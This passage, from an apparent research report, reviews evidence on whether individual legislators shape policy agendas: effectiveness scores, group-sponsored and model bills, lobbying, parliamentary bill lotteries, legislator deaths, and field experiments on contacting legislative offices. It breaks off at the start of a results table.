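If legislators mostly take their priorities from others, many will take up the same subject at about the same time, and it will matter less who files the first bill. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarises a study of this question by CSMaP, a centre for research on social media and politics at New York University. The researchers collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state and national politicians, news outlets and members of the public. They trained software to sort the tweets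 by subject, then used the order in which the groups took up each subject to estimate who was following whom.

State legislators followed members of Congress and the public in their own states, especially committed partisans who pay close attention to state politics. The full paper, *Bottom Up?* (2026), describes their response to regional news media as moderate. According to CSMaP, neither presidents nor national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had a substantial effect. An earlier study found that members of Congress are more likely to follow issue priorities than lead them, according to Kwakwa's summary for the American Political Science Association (*Congress Members Are More Likely to Follow Issue Priorities, Not Lead Them*).

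These findings are a serious objection to the idea that a state legislator acting alone puts an issue on the agenda. The objection is weaker for a risk that few constituents have heard of, because legislators have little public attention to follow.

Social media posts also may not reflect legislative work. A legislator can post about voice cloning every day without writing a bill, or spend a year drafting one without posting about it. Legislators who turn to a subject a week after the public may be reacting more slowly to the same event rather than following the public. A study of how legislators generally respond to outside groups could easily miss a single member who spends two years persuading a committee chair.

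### Work that the scores leave out

An effectiveness score credits only a bill's author, but legislators make a great deal of law in other ways. A committee may fold a small bill into a large one that is sure to pass, and the large bill's author then gets the credit. Members can also amend a colleague's bill.

Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, tried to count some of this work for members of the US House from 1989 to 2015. Their measure adds cosponsored bills, floor amendments, and text that a member first introduced in a failed bill and that later appeared in another member's bill. It gives more weight to rarer kinds of success. In the 2013–14 Congress, cosponsoring roughly 400 bills earned a member as much credit as passing one.

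To find reused text, Eatough and Preece split the bills into 911,711 sections and compared them by Jaccard similarity, which is the text two sections share divided by all the text in either. Two sections that share 80 of the 140 different words they contain between them have a similarity of 0.57. Anything above 0.35 counted as a probable match, which gave 17,013 cases in which a member's text had reappeared in another member's bill. In a typical two-year Congress, the average House member authored 0.4 bills that became law and had text in another 0.24 that became law. Counting only authored bills therefore misses more than a third of the combined total.

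The correction can change how effective a legislator appears. Congressional staff repeatedly named Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, the House's biggest "showhorse", meaning a member who seeks attention and does little work. In 2007–08 none of the 41 bills she authored became law, but she was an original cosponsor of 64 bills that did. Five of her amendments also became law, as did two bills by other members that contained her text. She scored 0.926 on the new measure, compared with a median of 0.084 for all members and years. Women in general gain from the correction, especially in the minority party. Minority-party women are about 19% as productive as majority-party men on the older scores and 69% as productive on the new measure.

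Reused text shows where a provision appeared before, but doesn't prove who thought of it. Two members may have copied the same outside group's draft. Tracing reused text also misses changes that members negotiate in committee if the wording wasn't in an earlier bill.

Neither measure counts blocking legislation, so single-handedly stopping a law on a new technology would not raise a senator's score. Volden and Wiseman note that Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican, and Paul Wellstone, a liberal Democrat, scored poorly although both had great influence in the Senate, where one determined member can hold up a bill.

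### Credit and effect

Even a score that captured all of this work would measure only a legislator's share of the credit, because scores in a chamber always average 1. If the chamber's best legislator left and it then passed half as many laws, the remaining members' scores would still average 1, even though they shared credit for fewer laws.

Effectiveness scores can also mislead because they depend on which bills a legislator chooses. Suppose Senator A authors ten routine bills, each with a 90% chance of passing whoever carries it. Senator B authors ten bills on new technologies, each with a 20% chance of passing, compared with 5% under another author. On average, nine of A's bills and two of B's become law, so A scores far higher if the bills have equal weight. But B's authorship adds an average of one and a half laws, while A's adds none. An advocate looking for someone to carry a difficult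 bill would therefore do better with B, despite B's lower score.

Promising bills may also go to certain legislators for reasons unrelated to skill. Bucchianeri and colleagues raise the possibility that party leaders help members in danger of losing their seats, or even give them bills to author. A committee chair may get the most important bills because everyone expects the chair to carry them.

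The 0.51-point advantage for state committee chairs may overstate a chair's power, because colleagues may choose chairs who were already effective. Comparing the same people before and after they become chairs would remove only some of this error, since members often get the post just as their influence is growing. A firmer estimate of what one legislator adds requires that legislator to leave because of an event unrelated to the bills, such as a sudden death.

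## Who writes the bills that legislators carry

Legislators often do not write the bills they introduce, though effectiveness scores treat those bills as their work. In 2015 the California assemblyman Ken Cooley introduced a bill to loosen the limits on how many carbon-emission allowances a company could hold. Asked about its wording, he said, "I am certainly not an energy expert," according to *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, an investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The bill's outside sponsor, a manufacturers' association, had asked technical and legal experts to draft the language.

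### How sponsorship works in California

A company, union, charity or public agency that wants a change in the law drafts a bill, sometimes with hired lawyers. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reported that the legislature's own lawyers also draft bills for powerful groups at public expense. The group that wants the bill then looks for a legislator to introduce it as its author. After the bill is introduced, committee staff write an analysis of it. The author's office can have the group named there as the sponsor, and groups that send the committee a letter are also listed. The sponsor writes talking points, testifies at hearings, lobbies members and gathers support from other organisations.

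Sponsors differ in how much control they keep over a bill. The legislative director of an anti-tax group told KQED that "we take ownership" of sponsored bills. Senator Jerry Hill counted a bill as sponsored only if lobbyists controlled it throughout, including decisions on which amendments to accept. His own bill on aircraft taxes therefore had no listed sponsor, although it came out of a meeting for which the airlines had drafted language, according to two participants.

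In California's 2013–14 session, 116 of the 120 legislators carried at least one bill with a listed sponsor, KQED found. Ed Chau, who later carried the state's consumer privacy bill, had 14, the second-highest number. The Assembly, the lower house, produced 65% of the sponsored bills and has two thirds of the seats, so these figures show no preference for it among sponsors, although KQED suggested that they concentrate there because it has more newcomers.

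### Whether sponsors help bills pass

*Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), by the political scientist Mary Kroeger, uses the committee analyses to study bills from 1993 to 2014. Of the bills introduced, 40% had an outside sponsor, compared with over 60% of those that became law. A sponsored bill was therefore at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as an unsponsored one (60/40 divided by 40/60).

Kroeger tested whether visible differences between bills explained why sponsored bills pass more often, by matching each one with an unsponsored bill that had similar measured features, including its author's membership in the majority party, its length, its number of cosponsors and whether it was urgent. Sponsored bills were still about 39 percentage points more likely to pass. The gap was about 21 points for bills with at least one sponsor that was not a state agency or local government. The lower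 figure is the better guide to technology bills from advocacy groups, since many agency bills are probably uncontroversial technical corrections.

Like Mintrom's controls, matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Groups may choose winnable bills and able legislators to carry them, and the records don't fully capture either quality. Suppose half the bills had an 80% chance of passing and half had a 20% chance, and groups sponsored four fifths of the first kind and one fifth of the second. Sponsored bills would then pass 36 percentage points more often than the others even if sponsorship had no effect. Kroeger partly addressed this by holding constant a bill's broad topic and, in a separate test, whether it had drawn any opposition at a hearing. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass in both tests, but groups' private judgement of a bill's chances could explain some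 of the difference.

Disclosure is also voluntary, so a group may keep its name off a bill that is likely to fail. The custom of naming sponsors was once strong. In the late 1980s, undercover FBI agents investigating corruption wrote two bills for invented companies, and the bill analyses named those companies as sponsors. But a legislator's chief of staff told KQED that people in the Capitol learned to name fewer sponsors after critical newspaper stories in 2010. The newspaper had found sponsors on 39% of bills from 2007–08, while KQED found them on 15% in 2013–14. Some of that drop may reflect KQED's method, a search for variations of "sponsored by" that could miss other wording.

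Kroeger tested how much hidden sponsorship would matter by relabelling random samples of failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored. Among Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014, relabelling 15% of these failures cut the advantage of sponsored bills from 44 points to 28, and relabelling 50% eliminated it. Hidden sponsorship would therefore have to be very common to explain the whole advantage.

Legislators also carry fewer group-sponsored bills as they gain experience. Assembly members authored about three fewer of these bills in their third term than in their first. They also authored about four fewer bills of their own, so part of the decline may reflect a general drop in activity. Still, the pattern fits the idea that newcomers rely on groups for expertise they don't yet have.

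### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time on firm supporters, whose votes they do not need to change. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this makes little sense if lobbying is mainly a way to buy votes or change minds. Donations are also implausibly small to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff cite estimates that farm groups won votes on two large farm bills by increasing their contributions by only $180 and $130. Legislators also regularly meet with think tanks and charities that have no money or voters to offer.

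Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators lack time more than conviction. A member cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist works on a few issues and knows them well. The lobbyist supplies policy research, draft amendments, speeches, and information about how colleagues will vote. This help lets legislators do more to pursue their goals without changing those goals.

In their model, a legislator divides a fixed budget of effort between one issue and everything else. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 30 of them on voice cloning. A consumer group then does 20 hours of work that the office would have done anyway. The senator now has the equivalent of 120 hours and, if priorities stay in proportion, spends 36 on voice cloning. Only 6 of the 20 donated hours go to the group's cause. If the senator already spent 80 of the 100 hours on the issue,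 16 of the 20 would go to it. Groups therefore have good reason to help their most committed allies.

Hall and Deardorff argue that most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because an office has to put in its own work to use the help. If a group adds an hour for each hour a senator's office spends on voice cloning, 30 hours of staff time produce 60 hours of work. Because each staff hour now produces more work on this issue than on any other, the senator may move another 10 hours to it from other bills. The group matches those hours too, bringing the total to 80. A group can thus greatly increase what a committed legislator does, but it can add little if the legislator does not care about the issue.

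The theory also predicts that groups will favour allies who get more done with the same effort, such as committee leaders. If so, some of chairs' advantage in effectiveness scores comes from the help they attract.

### Opponents and supporters in committee

Researchers seldom know which side lobbyists are on, but Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require organised interests to report their position on each bill they lobby. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used these reports to study more than 26,000 bills and test whether lobbying wins votes or affects which bills move forward. They found that lobbying did not win committee members' votes but strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Opposition predicted a bill's outcome better than support did. A bill was less likely to leave committee when at least half the lobbyists opposed it, even if others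 supported it.

These results fit Hall and Deardorff's theory, since a lobbyist who helps a friendly chair can affect the schedule without changing anyone's vote. They don't prove that the lobbying caused the outcome, because a costly or badly drafted bill may attract opponents and also fail on its merits. This is one reason for randomised tests of lobbying. The results are still discouraging for people who want a new technology regulated, because firms that want no law need only keep a bill off the agenda.

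Supporters with little money can send letters. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, examined 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 in areas that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. About four in ten of the bills failed in committee, but only 2% lost a floor vote. For each bill, they measured support from groups that were not major lobbyists with an index:

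**Diversity index = √(1 + S) × ln(1 + N)**

*S* is the number of these supporters. *N* is the effective number of kinds of group among the letter writers, which is 1 divided by the sum of each kind's squared share. If energy firms write six of ten letters and four other kinds of group write one each, the squared shares add up to 0.40, so *N* is 2.5 even though there are five kinds. The index therefore rises with the variety of supporters as well as their number. A bill on poultry inspections with 23 supporters and an *N* of 3.2 scored about 7, the same as an energy-efficiency bill with 51 supporters and an *N* of 1.6.

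Bills with an index of 0, meaning no letters of support, had a predicted 52% chance of leaving committee, and those with an index of 7 had an 84% chance. The index combines the number of letters with their variety, but variety still predicted success when the researchers separated the two. Variety stopped mattering once ten or more major lobbyists had written in support. Cohen and colleagues also cite a study by Lorenz of more than 4,700 bills in Congress, which found that varied coalitions mattered more in committee than large or rich ones.

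As with the teams in the case studies, people may support a bill partly because it seems likely to pass, and its author may already have removed the provisions the letter writers disliked. Cohen and colleagues also did not know which side the lobbyists on each bill had taken. The figures still suggest that much of the work of passing a bill is recruiting unlikely allies before the committee votes, which a sponsor can do as well as an author can.

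### One draft in many states

An outside group can offer the same text to legislators across the country. In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation that used software to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The software missed bills that borrowed an idea but changed the words.

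Some of the legislators knew little about the bills they sponsored. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 copied bills, only one of them as primary sponsor, without knowing where they came from. Of more than 50 sponsors reporters interviewed, about half knew they had used a model bill. Five insisted that a bill was their own work, although it contained passages that matched a model bill almost word for word.

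Such bills can spread with little help from any particular author. The "Right to Try" bill, for example, was meant to let terminally ill patients use drugs that regulators had not fully approved. A consultant to a chain of cancer hospitals coined the name, and the chain and the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, tested it on focus groups. The bill passed in 41 states and then in Congress. A historian studying one of those states might credit the bill's author there with a law that the campaign would probably have obtained through someone else.

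Still, 10,000 bills are only about 1% of those the reporters searched. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* warns against making sweeping claims about special interests before researchers have compared model bills with other sources of legislative text. Legislators also copy one another, so matching text in two states may have been copied from an earlier law.

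### Private drafters and public law

Critics object that voters elect legislators to write the law, and that private drafters answer to nobody. The objection is strongest when the public can't tell who drafted a bill. California's lobbying reports list the bills a lobbyist worked on but not what the work was, according to KQED, and neither house of the legislature requires members to disclose who wrote their bills. Dawn Penich-Thacker, who campaigned against a school voucher programme in Arizona, told the Center for Public Integrity that a model bill should cite its sources.

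Defenders of the practice reply that legislators need the help. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and give members few staff, and term limits remove members who have learned a subject. An attorney at a gun-control group told the Center for Public Integrity that "this is how all laws are written." Public-interest groups can research and draft bills without making campaign donations, so the practice doesn't serve only industry. Short staffing can't be the whole explanation, because California has one of the most professional legislatures in the world and outside groups commonly sponsor bills there too.

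Legislators who lack expertise have good reason to accept a draft from someone else, but not to hide who wrote it. They also may not understand the bill they introduce. Jerry Sonnenberg, a Colorado state senator, introduced a model bill on asbestos lawsuits and relied on "my experts" to explain it at a hearing. He did not know that one of them worked for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal-reform institute. A legislator who can't judge a draft on their own can't easily tell which amendments would ruin it or whom it is meant to benefit.

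### The author's share

More than 60% of new California laws had a listed sponsor, but that figure does not measure how much credit sponsors deserve, because a bill's author and its sponsor each supply something the other needs. Hall and Deardorff note that a lobbyist cannot replace the legislator's formal access to the process, contacts, standing with colleagues and effort. The author's share of the credit therefore depends on how easily the sponsor could find another legislator to carry the bill.

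The separate effects of a legislator and an outside group on a bill's chances need not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a voice-cloning bill has a 25% chance of passing if a senator and a consumer group work on it together, and a 5% chance if neither does, so together they add 20 points. The senator working alone would give it a 12% chance, so the group adds 13 points. The senator's effect depends on whether someone else could fill the same role. If the group could recruit a nearly equal replacement, the bill would have a 20% chance without the senator, who then adds only 5 points. If nobody else would take the bill seriously, its chance without the senator might be 6%, and the senator adds 19 points. The separate effects total 18 points in the first case and 32 in the second.

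Sponsors of routine bills in California can probably find a legislator to carry them easily, since nearly every legislator there is willing to carry a sponsored bill. Finding one may be much harder when powerful firms oppose the bill, even if advocacy groups have a draft ready, as they did with some of California's AI safety bills. A case history should therefore record whether the sponsor approached other legislators first, and whether they refused.

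## Lotteries, deaths and shocks as tests of individual influence

Researchers cannot tell from bill records whether an author whose bills often pass is skilful or happened to have promising bills, because statistical controls remove only measured differences. A lottery also removes unmeasured differences, on average.

Suppose 40 of a parliament's 200 backbenchers (members who are not ministers) are unusually able. If members decide for themselves whether to propose a bill, 30 of the able ones might do so along with 30 of the rest. Half of the proposers are then able, compared with 10 of the 140 members who stayed out. If a lottery instead gives 100 members the right to propose, about 20 able members will win and about 20 will lose. Winners and losers will also be about equally ambitious and well connected, although nobody has measured either quality. If the groups later differ by more than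 chance would produce, the difference is an effect of winning:

**Effect of winning = average outcome for winners − average outcome for losers**

Several parliaments allocate debating time by lottery, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Unexpected deaths provide another because they remove legislators for reasons unrelated to their bills.

### Canada's lottery

Since 2004, the Canadian House of Commons has put its members, except ministers and their parliamentary secretaries, in random order at the start of each parliament. Each member may propose one bill or motion when their turn comes, and nearly all do, but the parliament ends before everyone has had a turn.

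Peter Loewen and colleagues first used this lottery in 2014 to test whether proposing something wins votes. They found little benefit overall in the first two parliaments, but governing-party members who won the right to propose received 2.73 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than those who didn't win it. This was surprising because Canadians mostly vote for parties rather than individual candidates.

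The result did not hold when Green and Sevi (2022), in *The effects of proposal power on incumbents' vote share*, added four more parliaments, for a total of 1,266 incumbents who stood again. The estimated bonus for governing-party members fell to 0.06 points. For all members together, the estimated gain from winning the lottery was 0.598 points, with a standard error (the amount an estimate typically varies by chance) of 0.520. The effects that fit the data, within about two standard errors of the estimate, range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.6, so the true effect could be zero.

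In each of the first two parliaments, winning appeared to help governing-party members over three points more than it helped the others. In all four later parliaments, it appeared to help them less. Researchers who compare subgroups will sometimes find a large difference by chance, and the best safeguard is to test it on new data.

Parliament adopted 63% of the proposals from governing-party members and 23% of those from the opposition. These rates overstate how often members changed the law, because a third of the proposals were motions, which are easier to pass than bills and carry less weight. If voters rewarded members for getting results, governing-party winners should have gained more votes, but they did not. An advocate who wants a Canadian backbencher to take up voice cloning therefore has little basis for promising extra votes, and the member would have to care about the subject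 or want something else from it.

Support from colleagues may help explain the result. Up to 20 members can join a proposal as seconders before its main debate, and proposals with more seconders pass more often. If members traded favours, those near the top of the list would second others' proposals more often to gain support for their own. *Legislative reciprocity* (Sevi and Green, 2025) found no such pattern, and members near the bottom may have seconded slightly more.

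Only members who win the right to propose something can receive seconds, so they might also feel obliged to return the favour in the next parliament. They were 0.13 percentage points more likely than other members to second a given colleague's proposal in that parliament, but the standard error was nearly as large, at 0.12. Sevi and Green conclude that members mostly support people who are already like them, usually in the same party.

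The study can't rule out favour trading, however, because seconding is rare. Among 51,679 pairs of members who could both propose, one member seconded the other in only 1.4%. An increase of 0.13 percentage points would be noticeable against that low rate. Members may also trade votes or help in committee, which the seconding records would not show.

### New Zealand's biscuit tin

New Zealand holds its lottery for private members' bills, known there as members' bills, whenever parliament's agenda has room for another. Each bill has a numbered token, and an official draws one from a biscuit tin. According to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025), about 90 bills compete for eight places. Unlike Canadian members, New Zealand members enter a particular bill, and since 2011 they have had to submit a complete draft.

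A member can use this system to raise a new technology without waiting for a minister. 1News' *Politics in a biscuit tin* (2026) describes a member's bill that would make it a crime to create or distribute harmful deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images or recordings of people. The bill has attracted support from both ACT, a right-wing party, and Te Pāti Māori, which disagrees with ACT on most things. Members also enter bills they do not expect to pass, because just lodging one can produce headlines about their party's position.

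Having a bill drawn may improve a member's standing with voters. *Luck of the Draw?* (Williams and Indridason, 2014) studied the parliament elected in 2008, whose members entered 402 bills and had 26 drawn. Among survey respondents who could name their constituency MP, approval was higher for MPs who had had a bill drawn. Members who enter more often are more likely to have a bill drawn, so Williams and Indridason also compared MPs with the same number of entries.

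Higher approval did not clearly lead to more votes. *Legislative Activity and Private Benefits* (Morelli, Osnabrügge and Vannoni, 2018) reports that the later, published version of the study found no link between proposing a bill and a constituency MP's vote share. The 2018 paper examines a different reward, the gifts and outside payments that MPs must declare, such as trips, hospitality and consulting fees. Its data cover 47 ballots from 2009 to 2016, with 3,056 entries. Members had 117 bills drawn, and 16 became law.

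In a typical year, about 28% of entrants reported a gift or payment. Having a bill drawn raised the probability of reporting one by about 7 percentage points, although some versions of the estimate fall just short of statistical significance. Members whose bills passed were about 33 percentage points more likely to report a gift or payment than members whose bills were drawn and failed.

The 33-point gap is much weaker evidence than the 7-point effect because the ballot decides only whose bill parliament debates. Other members decide whether it passes, and a well-connected MP may be better at both passing bills and attracting invitations. Morelli and colleagues control for seniority and ministerial experience, but 16 successful bills are too few to control for much else. They argue that companies and associations court members who seem likely to become influential. If so, an MP whose bill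 passes may attract benefits from private interests that want access, including firms the MP might later regulate.

### Britain's Friday bills

In Britain, the MPs who win the ballot have by far the best chance of passing a private member's bill, but they still need the government's consent. The ballot gives 20 MPs priority for debating time in each session. Other MPs can also present bills, but these usually get no debate. According to *Private members' bills*, a guide from the London think tank Institute for Government, members introduced 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024. Only 110 became law, and about three quarters of those came from ballot winners.

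The House of Commons normally debates private members' bills on 13 Fridays in a session. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can keep talking until the day's business ends. Supporters can force a vote only if 100 MPs back them, and that many are rarely present on a Friday. Opponents used delay to stop Enoch Powell's 1980s bill against embryo research. A bill that runs out of time can still proceed without debate, but a single objection will block it. In 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope objected to a bill against upskirting, which means secretly taking pictures under someone's clothes.

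Ministers can also stop a bill that requires new public spending, because it needs a money resolution and only the government can propose one. Departments can also help ballot winners by offering them minor measures already drafted, known as handout bills. An MP who accepts one may end the session with a law that civil servants wrote and a minister wanted, and that law would count towards the MP's legislative effectiveness score.

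Government support is a better guide to a bill's prospects than its author's skill, but individual members have sometimes secured major reforms. In the 1960s, private members' bills legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales. That decade, 172 private members' bills became law, compared with 110 in the fourteen years to 2024.

In 2006 Pablo Rodriguez, an opposition Liberal in Canada, introduced a bill to make the Conservative government meet its targets under the Kyoto climate agreement. The government opposed the bill but had no majority, and the House of Commons passed it in 2007 with the support of every opposition party. A backbencher can therefore overcome ministers' opposition, but only when enough other members already want to defeat the government.

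### When a legislator dies

A member's death comes closer than a lottery to showing what one person contributes, because it removes the member instead of giving them an opportunity. Garro (2020), in *The Role of Connections in Congressional Lawmaking*, studied members of the US House of Representatives after a colleague from the same state died. Members from the same state tend to work together closely but are otherwise similar to the rest of the House, so members from other states serve as a comparison group.

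After a legislator died, the effectiveness of the remaining members from the same state fell by 16%. The drop was concentrated in the early stages of lawmaking, when a bill needs influential supporters for a committee to consider it. This is direct evidence that one legislator can affect how far other people's bills get, and it fits the view that individuals matter more for getting an issue considered than for the final vote.

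A member with an average score of 1 would fall to 0.84, a loss of about a third of the advantage that House members get from belonging to the majority party. But because the scores are relative, the House may still have passed as many laws as before, with other states' bills replacing those that stalled. The fall was also larger after the death of a committee chair, so part of what colleagues lost was probably access to the chair's powers, which pass to a successor, rather than anything personal to the chair.

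Deaths can also change which party has more members. Nine of the 96 US senators died during the Congress of 1953–54, and the Democrats briefly outnumbered the Republicans in 1954, although the Republicans had begun with a narrow majority. Committees and their chairs stayed the same because everyone expected the dead senators' replacements to come from their own parties. But the deaths changed which party could win a party-line vote on the floor, including votes on procedure.

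The Senate's agenda changed with the party balance. Each vote divides senators at some point on a left-right scale, and that point depends partly on the existing policy the bill would replace. A bill to change a conservative policy tends to split senators further to the right. During the Democratic spell, the average dividing point was about one standard deviation further right than under the Republicans, which suggests that the Senate was voting on more bills to undo conservative policies. The dividing point moved back when the Republicans regained their numbers.

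This is one short period with relatively few votes, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Across the Senates from 1947 to 2018, a change of majority was associated with a shift of only 0.11 standard deviations. Still, the episode shows that a senator with no skill or interest in a subject can affect the agenda by holding the seat that gives one party the majority. An advocate for a new technology law might gain more from the result of one close election than from finding a better author for the bill.

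### Mass shootings and fixed positions

In Kingdon's theory, a focusing event can open a policy window. Mass shootings are a severe test of this idea because they are sudden, horrifying, and occur in particular legislators' districts. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, asked whether a shooting changes how the local legislator votes on guns.

They scored 14,585 state legislators on their votes on firearm bills from 2011 to 2022. The method compares legislators two at a time. If *p* is the probability that legislator A is more supportive of gun restrictions than legislator B, then:

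**log[p / (1 − p)] = A's score − B's score**

Two legislators with equal scores are equally likely to be the more supportive, and one who scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being the more supportive. Chen and Kappelman then adjusted the scores to make them comparable from year to year.

The main test covers 53 shootings and 90 legislators who served both before and after a shooting in their district. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in these legislators' scores with the change over the same period among legislators with no shooting in their districts. The estimated effect was 0.024 points (standard error 0.065), which is close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the typical spread between legislators. School shootings and the deadliest shootings had no detectable effect either.

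Individual stories can suggest otherwise. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, John McKinney, the Republican leader in Connecticut's senate, helped pass one of the strictest gun laws in the country. His score moved sharply towards restriction, but shifts of that size were about as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts. Nearly all of his shift had already appeared in his score for 2012, and the shooting took place on 14 December of that year.

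Party pressure may explain part of the result. A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned every tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this, but the legislator posted nothing about gun policy for the next 181 days.

An event can affect what a legislature works on without changing anyone's mind. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a mass shooting increases the number of firearm bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year. The number of laws passed that loosen gun restrictions doubles in Republican-controlled legislatures, while the number of gun laws passed in Democratic-controlled ones doesn't change significantly. Mass shootings seem to give the party that already controls the legislature an opportunity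 to act, and it may pass the opposite of what campaigners want.

Gun policy is a poor guide to new technology in one important respect, because almost every legislator has a settled position on guns and the parties punish dissent. A legislator who has never voted on voice cloning has no record to defend, so a scandal could influence them much more. That influence would probably shrink once the parties took sides.

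### Laws that would not otherwise exist

None of these studies measures how many laws exist because of a particular legislator. Most of their outcomes concern legislators' rewards or behaviour. The lottery studies show how the chance to propose something affects a member's votes, approval, gifts and exchanges of support. Garro measures the output of a dead member's colleagues, while the work on Senate deaths looks at what came to a vote and the work on shootings looks at how legislators voted.

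Counting the laws that lottery winners pass would not show how much influence they had. The British ballot always has 20 places, so an MP who wins one takes it from another who might have used it just as well. The law can also change even if a bill fails. After Chope blocked the upskirting bill, the government introduced its own. The Canadian MP Svend Robinson's 2001 bill to legalise same-sex marriage failed, but same-sex marriage became legal four years later. Robinson may have brought that date forward or had no effect on it.

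New Zealand's ballot could provide a better test, because it leaves a record of the bills that lost. Morelli and colleagues' data contain 679 separate bills, of which 117 were drawn. Researchers could check whether the main proposal in each bill became law within, say, five years by any route, including a government bill. If this happened to 20% of the drawn bills and 12% of the others, being drawn would have raised the chance of becoming law by 8 percentage points. The standard error would be about 4 points, so the existing data could only just detect this effect. Researchers would also have to allow for some bills staying in the ballot longer and so having more chances to be drawn.

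Even this test would show only what debating time adds to a typical member's bill. Measuring what an unusually good author adds would require assigning similar bills to different authors at random. Britain's handout bills come closest to this, because a lottery determines which MPs are available to carry them. But these bills already have the government's support, so the author's skill probably matters less for them than for almost any other bill.

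## Field experiments on what moves legislators

Researchers can randomise who contacts a legislator, in what setting and with what message, though they can rarely assign bills to authors at random. In these field experiments, an organisation that already lobbies or advises legislators randomly chooses which offices to approach or which version of a message to send them. This tests a policy entrepreneur's everyday work of getting busy people to pay attention and then take a position. Most of the experiments measure outcomes well short of a law, such as a click, a meeting or a name added to a bill.

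### Getting an office's attention

In a field experiment for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an artificial intelligence (AI) think tank that emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails did neither. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. Emails that presented AI as an ethical question got as much engagement as those that presented it as an economic one.

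These percentages are relative to the control group, so a large increase can represent very few offices. If 3% of control offices clicked on a link, a 34% increase would bring the rate to about 4%, or one more office in a hundred. The story and the expert information would then differ by less than one office in five hundred, which is no reason to prefer stories. Schiff's study of federal AI strategy found that ethical concerns often did not lead to specific proposals. Since legislators' offices seem as willing to read about ethics as about the economy, the difficulty probably arises after they have read about it.

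Several steps also separate a click from a bill. The person who clicks may be an aide, who has to tell the legislator. The legislator then has to choose this subject over the office's other possible work, find a draft and introduce it. Suppose one in twenty offices that click later agrees to a meeting, and one in ten of those meetings leads to a bill. It would then take an average of 200 clicks to get one bill introduced.

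Emails can also change how legislators talk about a subject they are already working on. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a trial from the COVID-19 pandemic, academics emailed fact sheets to randomly chosen state legislators on health committees. These legislators published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19 than the control group. They already had good reason to discuss the virus, so the trial provides little evidence on how to get a neglected subject onto the agenda.

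Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether senior people in congressional offices are more likely to attend a meeting when they are told that the other attendees are political donors. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the US House for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's supporters who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The emails to 64 offices described them as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them only as constituents. Neither version suggested that they had donated to that particular member.

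The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to meet 8 of the 64 groups of "donors" (12.5%), but only 3 of the 127 groups of "constituents" (2.4%). Offices were only slightly more likely to offer donors a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), so the label mainly affected how senior an official the group met. The label had no visible effect on support for the bill, which nine members cosponsored during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. Several of the nine had offices that never answered the email. Kalla and Broockman point out that nine cosponsors are too few to show whether access wins support.

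### The same briefing from two people

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether briefings led legislators to support bills publicly by cosponsoring them. As an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a Southern state's legislature, Zelizer briefed 76 members of the lower house. Each member was briefed on four bills drawn at random from a list of 16, and the other 12 served as a comparison for the same member. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between bills and between members, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 304 briefings on individual bills produced about 15 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one per bill.

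Briefings did not always increase support. One bill contained a drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Members Zelizer had briefed on this bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Only about 19 members received this briefing, but the result suggests that rushing out a bill on a technology few people understand is risky, and that opponents with accurate information can also use briefings to reduce support.

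Legislators in this state had unusually little information about veterans. The legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years before, and none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Legislators may know just as little about a new technology, which is a reason to expect briefings on it to matter. But the firms that make the technology will usually have lobbyists.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports a further experiment in the same chamber, run in 2016 to test whether it mattered who gave the briefing. The caucus staffer from the earlier experiment met some members, and a citizen advocate took the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who interviewed legislators on a public-access television show, so was not a stranger to members. In three more experiments in a Northern state,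 a private college's lobbyist and the president of a colleges' association emailed members about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

| Experiment | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
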